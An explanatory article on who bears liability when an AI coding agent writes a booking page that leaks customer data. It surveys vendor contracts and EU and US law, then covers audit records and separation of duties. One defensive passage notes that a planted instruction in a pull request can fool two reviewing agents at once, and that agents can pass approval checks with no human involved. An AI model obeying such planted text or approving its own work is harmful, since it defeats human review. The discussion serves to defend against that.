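Whoever approves a change may have to answer for it. Suppose the yoga studio publishes the booking page that doesn't check whose booking it shows. Cursor's agent wrote the page, and the developer approved it after reading the summary. Within a week, Ben has copied the names, phone numbers and injuries of 2,000 customers.

Ana, one of those customers, has a contract only with the studio. The law determines whom she can claim against, but who ends up paying depends largely on the contracts between the companies.

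| Party | Part in the leak | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Approved the change | The employer usually answers for mistakes made at work |
| Studio | Ran the site and held the data | The main target of any claim |
| Tool maker | Its agent wrote the faulty page | Protected by contract against the studio, less clearly by law against Ana |
| Model maker | Its model generated the code | No contract with the studio, and hard for Ana to reach |
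| Hosting company | Ran the servers | Responsible for its servers, but not usually for the studio's code |

### What the contracts leave to the customer

Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for Cursor's business customers, puts nearly all of this risk on the studio. In the version online in early December 2026, Anysphere supplies the agent's output "as is" and makes the customer responsible for judging whether it is safe to use. A customer who lets Cursor run code without confirmation accepts all the risks, including data loss and security flaws. Cloud agents run every command without confirmation, so the clause probably covers them.

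Anysphere promises that Cursor will work substantially as its documentation describes, and to make reasonable efforts to keep out malware. If the studio proved a breach of these promises, it could normally recover no more than it had paid in the previous 12 months. Amplifying lists the Teams plan from $40 a month, or $480 a year for one developer. If contacting and helping each affected customer costs $10, the leak would cost the studio $20,000, and it could recover at most 2.4% of that. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but a separate clause rules out compensation for lost data, revenue or profits, with no such exception.

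The studio's own liability may have no cap. Customers must not send Anysphere data with special legal protection, such as regulated health or payment card data, and a customer who breaks this rule loses the cap on its liability. EU law gives health information extra protection, so letting the agent read about customers' injuries could break the rule.

Individual users can claim less, because Anysphere's *Terms of Service* limits claims to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, which comes to $120 on a $20-a-month plan. The studio has no contract with the model maker, because it buys the model through Cursor. Anysphere's business contract disclaims warranties on behalf of model makers and cloud hosts, and SpaceXAI, now part of the same group, can also rely on the contract's limits.

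Replit both makes the tool and hosts the apps built with it. It publishes a table that divides responsibility between itself and its users. Replit takes responsibility for code generation, the agent's harness, the servers and the backups. It leaves users responsible for checking that the code is correct and secure, deciding who can see which data, and dealing with leaks that start in their apps, such as the booking leak.

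Replit holds users responsible because, it says, only they know what the app should do. That is true of a cancellation policy, but it is much less convincing for a missing access check, which Replit's agent left out and the owner can't see. Replit advises users to read the code, "especially around authentication", although it sells the product to people who can't read code.

The February version of Replit's Commercial Agreement (Replit, 2026) also caps business customers' claims at 12 months' fees. It requires customers to defend Replit if their use of the platform harms a third party, so if Ana sued Replit, the studio might have to pay Replit's lawyers. Free and Core users have separate terms, and ConductAtlas' *Limitation on all categories of damages* quotes a clause in them that excludes even direct damages. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that since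 August these users must take disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days.

Switching tools wouldn't help the studio much. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* disclaims all liability for what happens when a customer fails to review the output. Such terms are partly reasonable, since a company charging $20 a month can't insure every app its customers build. But they also leave the companies best placed to prevent a common fault with little financial reason to do so.

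### What European law adds

Ana's most direct claim is under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The studio is the "controller" because it decides how and why to use her data. It must keep the data secure, normally report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, and compensate people for harm caused by a violation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that fear of misuse can count as harm. In 2024 it ruled that a controller can't escape liability just by blaming someone who works under its authority. By the same reasoning, the studio would find it hard to blame an agent.

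Under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including software that people use online. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A company can't use its terms to exclude this liability.

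Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its customers' bookings. The directive's preamble distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data and leaves leaks to the GDPR, so Ana could use the directive only if the leak had led to a covered harm, such as a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

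Even then, it isn't clear whether Ana could hold the tool maker liable. The directive's preamble treats "mere source code" as information, not a product. The finished booking site is software, so the studio may well count as its manufacturer, but Cursor supplied only code. The maker of a defective component is also liable, but the model was used to write the page and isn't a component of it. Ana would probably have to argue that Cursor itself is defective, and a court would have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect a coding agent to be. Cursor's warnings about errors wouldn't settle that, because under the directive a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe.

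Agents also complicate the rules on later changes to a product. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes responsible as its manufacturer. If the studio's agent rewrites part of a booking system that the studio bought, the studio would probably count as the manufacturer, but the directive has no specific rule for changes that an agent makes without being asked. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault for harm involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

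The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers preventing and reporting security failures, not compensating victims. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include software. Under the adopted text, reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and most others, such as secure design and fixing vulnerabilities, start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. In November 2025 the Commission proposed creating a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws and extending the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours.

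The studio's website alone probably falls outside the Act, but a phone booking app would be covered, along with the server it depends on. Cursor's editor is also covered. The Act counts an incident as severe if it could put malicious code on users' systems, a description that fits the October attack on Cursor's extension marketplace.

The Act requires manufacturers to take care when they build in other people's components, but it doesn't specify whether code from an agent is such a component or the manufacturer's own work. It is also unclear when a manufacturer "becomes aware" of a problem that only an agent has detected. If a monitoring agent flags an attack on Friday night and nobody reads the alert until Monday, the 24-hour deadline may already have passed. A company would be wise to have someone on call at all hours to receive such alerts.

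### The position in the United States

The US has no general federal law on liability for defective software, so Ana's claim would rest mainly on state law. She could argue that the studio was negligent because a reasonable business would have tested whether one customer could open another's booking. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligent work. Software isn't a legal person, so the agent can't be held liable in the studio's place.

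California has made the last point explicit. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, or argue that others were partly at fault. The studio could therefore argue that Cursor's mistake contributed to the harm, and Cursor could argue that the developer's approval did.

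A product liability claim against the tool maker would be harder. US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, and many don't allow such claims for purely financial loss. Courts may be becoming more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot app to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but that case concerned a death rather than financial loss.

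Regulators can act without a claim from Ana. The Federal Trade Commission treats poor data security as an unfair business practice, and a federal appeals court upheld its power to do so in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Every state also requires companies to notify people about certain leaks. States define these leaks differently, so a company might have to report a leaked list of injuries but not a list of phone numbers. California lets consumers claim a fixed sum after some breaches without proving a loss, but only from businesses above a certain size, which would exclude most yoga studios.

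### A record of who did what

Whichever law applies, the studio will have to reconstruct what happened. If the owner asked for a page where customers see only their own bookings, the agent ignored an instruction, but if nobody mentioned access, the request was incomplete. The code looks the same in both cases, so the studio will need other evidence to tell them apart.

A useful record connects the change to the person who asked for it, the exact instruction, the agent and model that carried it out, the tests, and the person who approved it. A team could put a summary in the commit itself, as in this invented example:

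```text
Show customers their booking details

Requested-by: owner@studio.example
Instruction: ticket 218
Agent-run: cloud-7f3c
Model: claude-opus-5.5
Approved-by: developer@studio.example
```

The commit often contains much less, especially for edits accepted in Cursor's editor, which appear under the developer's name. If Ben's attack leads to an investigation, the commit history may make it look as though the developer typed the faulty function by hand. Amplifying also found credits that name a model but not the tool that ran it, and warns that nobody has independently verified any of these labels.

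Cursor's AI Code Tracking, a feature for companies, narrows this gap by estimating how much of each commit came from AI, even when only the developer's name is on it. Tech Dev Notes records that Cursor updated its documentation in September 2026 to include command-line and cloud agents in the feature, with their commits labelled by source. With this feature, the studio could see that an agent wrote the function, but not what the developer had asked for.

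Other features supply some of the missing information. A cloud agent can look up the identifier and owner of its run, and a script could copy them into the commit. Companies can export cloud agents' prompts and replies to their own monitoring systems. An automation can run under its own account, so the log doesn't attribute its work to the employee who set it up, but the company still has to name someone who is responsible for it. Because Cursor can choose a model automatically for each request, the record should include the model that ran, not just the setting "Auto".

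The studio should keep its own copy of its prompts. Under Anysphere's business contract, customers can download their data for 30 days after the contract ends, and Anysphere then deletes it. The same contract allows two years for claims under state law. A studio that changes tools in January and learns of the leak in June could still have a claim after Anysphere has deleted the prompts that could support it.

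### Writing and approving

Many companies don't let the person who wrote a code change approve it. Accountants call this separation of duties and use it to stop the same clerk from preparing and signing a payment. It protects against fraud, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and against error, because a second person may notice what the first one missed. Where a company relies on manual code review, PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires someone other than the author to do it.

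Software usually enforces the rule by comparing accounts. GitHub, for example, doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it. Agents have their own accounts, so a change can pass this check with only one person involved, or none.

| Who asked for the change | Who wrote it | Who approved it | Accounts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Colleague | 2 | 2 |
| Developer | Agent in the editor, under the developer's name | Colleague | 2 | 2 |
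| Developer | Cloud agent, under its own name | The same developer | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody; a schedule started it | Cloud agent | Reviewing agent | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, the developer has effectively approved her own work. A team can prevent this by treating whoever instructs an agent as an author of the change. GitHub does this for its Copilot agent by not counting the requester's approval towards the required number of approvals.

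The arrangement in the last row may still catch errors, but it gives weak protection against deliberate harm. Two agents that read the same pull request also read any instruction planted in it, so the same trick can fool both at once, which rarely happens with two employees. One administrator may also control both agents' rules. If a team lets agents approve low-risk changes, someone other than the approval policy's author should approve the policy, and the agents shouldn't be able to edit it. The studio has only one developer, so it can't follow the rule for every change, but it could pay an outsider to review those that affect payments or customer records.

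### When a supplier withdraws

A team that keeps good records and separates its duties can still lose the tool it depends on. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the product on 12 November, giving developers 76 days' notice.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It cites Twitter's breach of a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI also decided not to supply Cursor with any new models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra.

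Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Hart's *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of the product's AI traffic at only 5%. That figure is an average across customers who differ widely, and a team that uses an OpenAI model for every review would lose its whole review step.

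IDC, a market research firm, thinks OpenAI's worry had a real basis. A company can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Cursor handles many such answers about code, and its new owner is developing Grok, a rival model. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of distillation. IDC also points out that the withdrawal would help OpenAI's own agent, Codex, so OpenAI had a commercial motive as well. Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf.

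The cutoff never took effect, though teams had spent the autumn moving to other models because of it. The November deadline passed under an extension with no announced end, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI agreed to keep its GPT-6 models in the product and widen access to Astra. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions stronger protections on security and use. OpenAI may therefore have cared more about the conditions of use than about who owned Cursor, though the companies haven't disclosed the financial terms.

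Replacing a model means rechecking the studio's rules, spending limits and decisions about which changes can merge automatically, because they are all based on experience with the old model. A new model may fail to follow a rule that the old one followed, or flag twice as many harmless changes. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own keys, but *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that a personal key can't restore features that depend on access through Cursor itself. Each team would also have had a separate contract and bill from OpenAI.

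Small changes to the tool can also break a pipeline. AlternativeTo reports that from 7 December, people who call the agent from Slack or GitHub must write "@Build" instead of "@Cursor", although automations that use the programming interface will still work. If the studio's bug-report form inserts "@Cursor" automatically, reports may still reach the channel without any agent picking them up. Anysphere promises business customers at least 30 days' notice of most changes to its terms that materially affect their rights, but it can alter or end the service for individuals without notice.

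Using several suppliers also adds risk. Suppose a pipeline needs four, for the tool, the coding model, the reviewing model and the hosting, and each has a 5% chance of a disruptive change in a given year. The chance of at least one disruption is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A backup supplier reduces this risk only if it can do the same job, which a team can't know without trying it.

The studio could prepare by keeping its rules, specifications and tests as ordinary files in its own repository, and by running a few typical tasks on a second model every few months. Its merge rules and release steps should work without the agent, so that a person can repair the site if the agent is unavailable. Replit users have more to move, including the database and the hosting. Replit's Commercial Agreement gives business customers 30 days after the agreement ends to move their content, which is little time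 to rebuild a live booking system for the first time.
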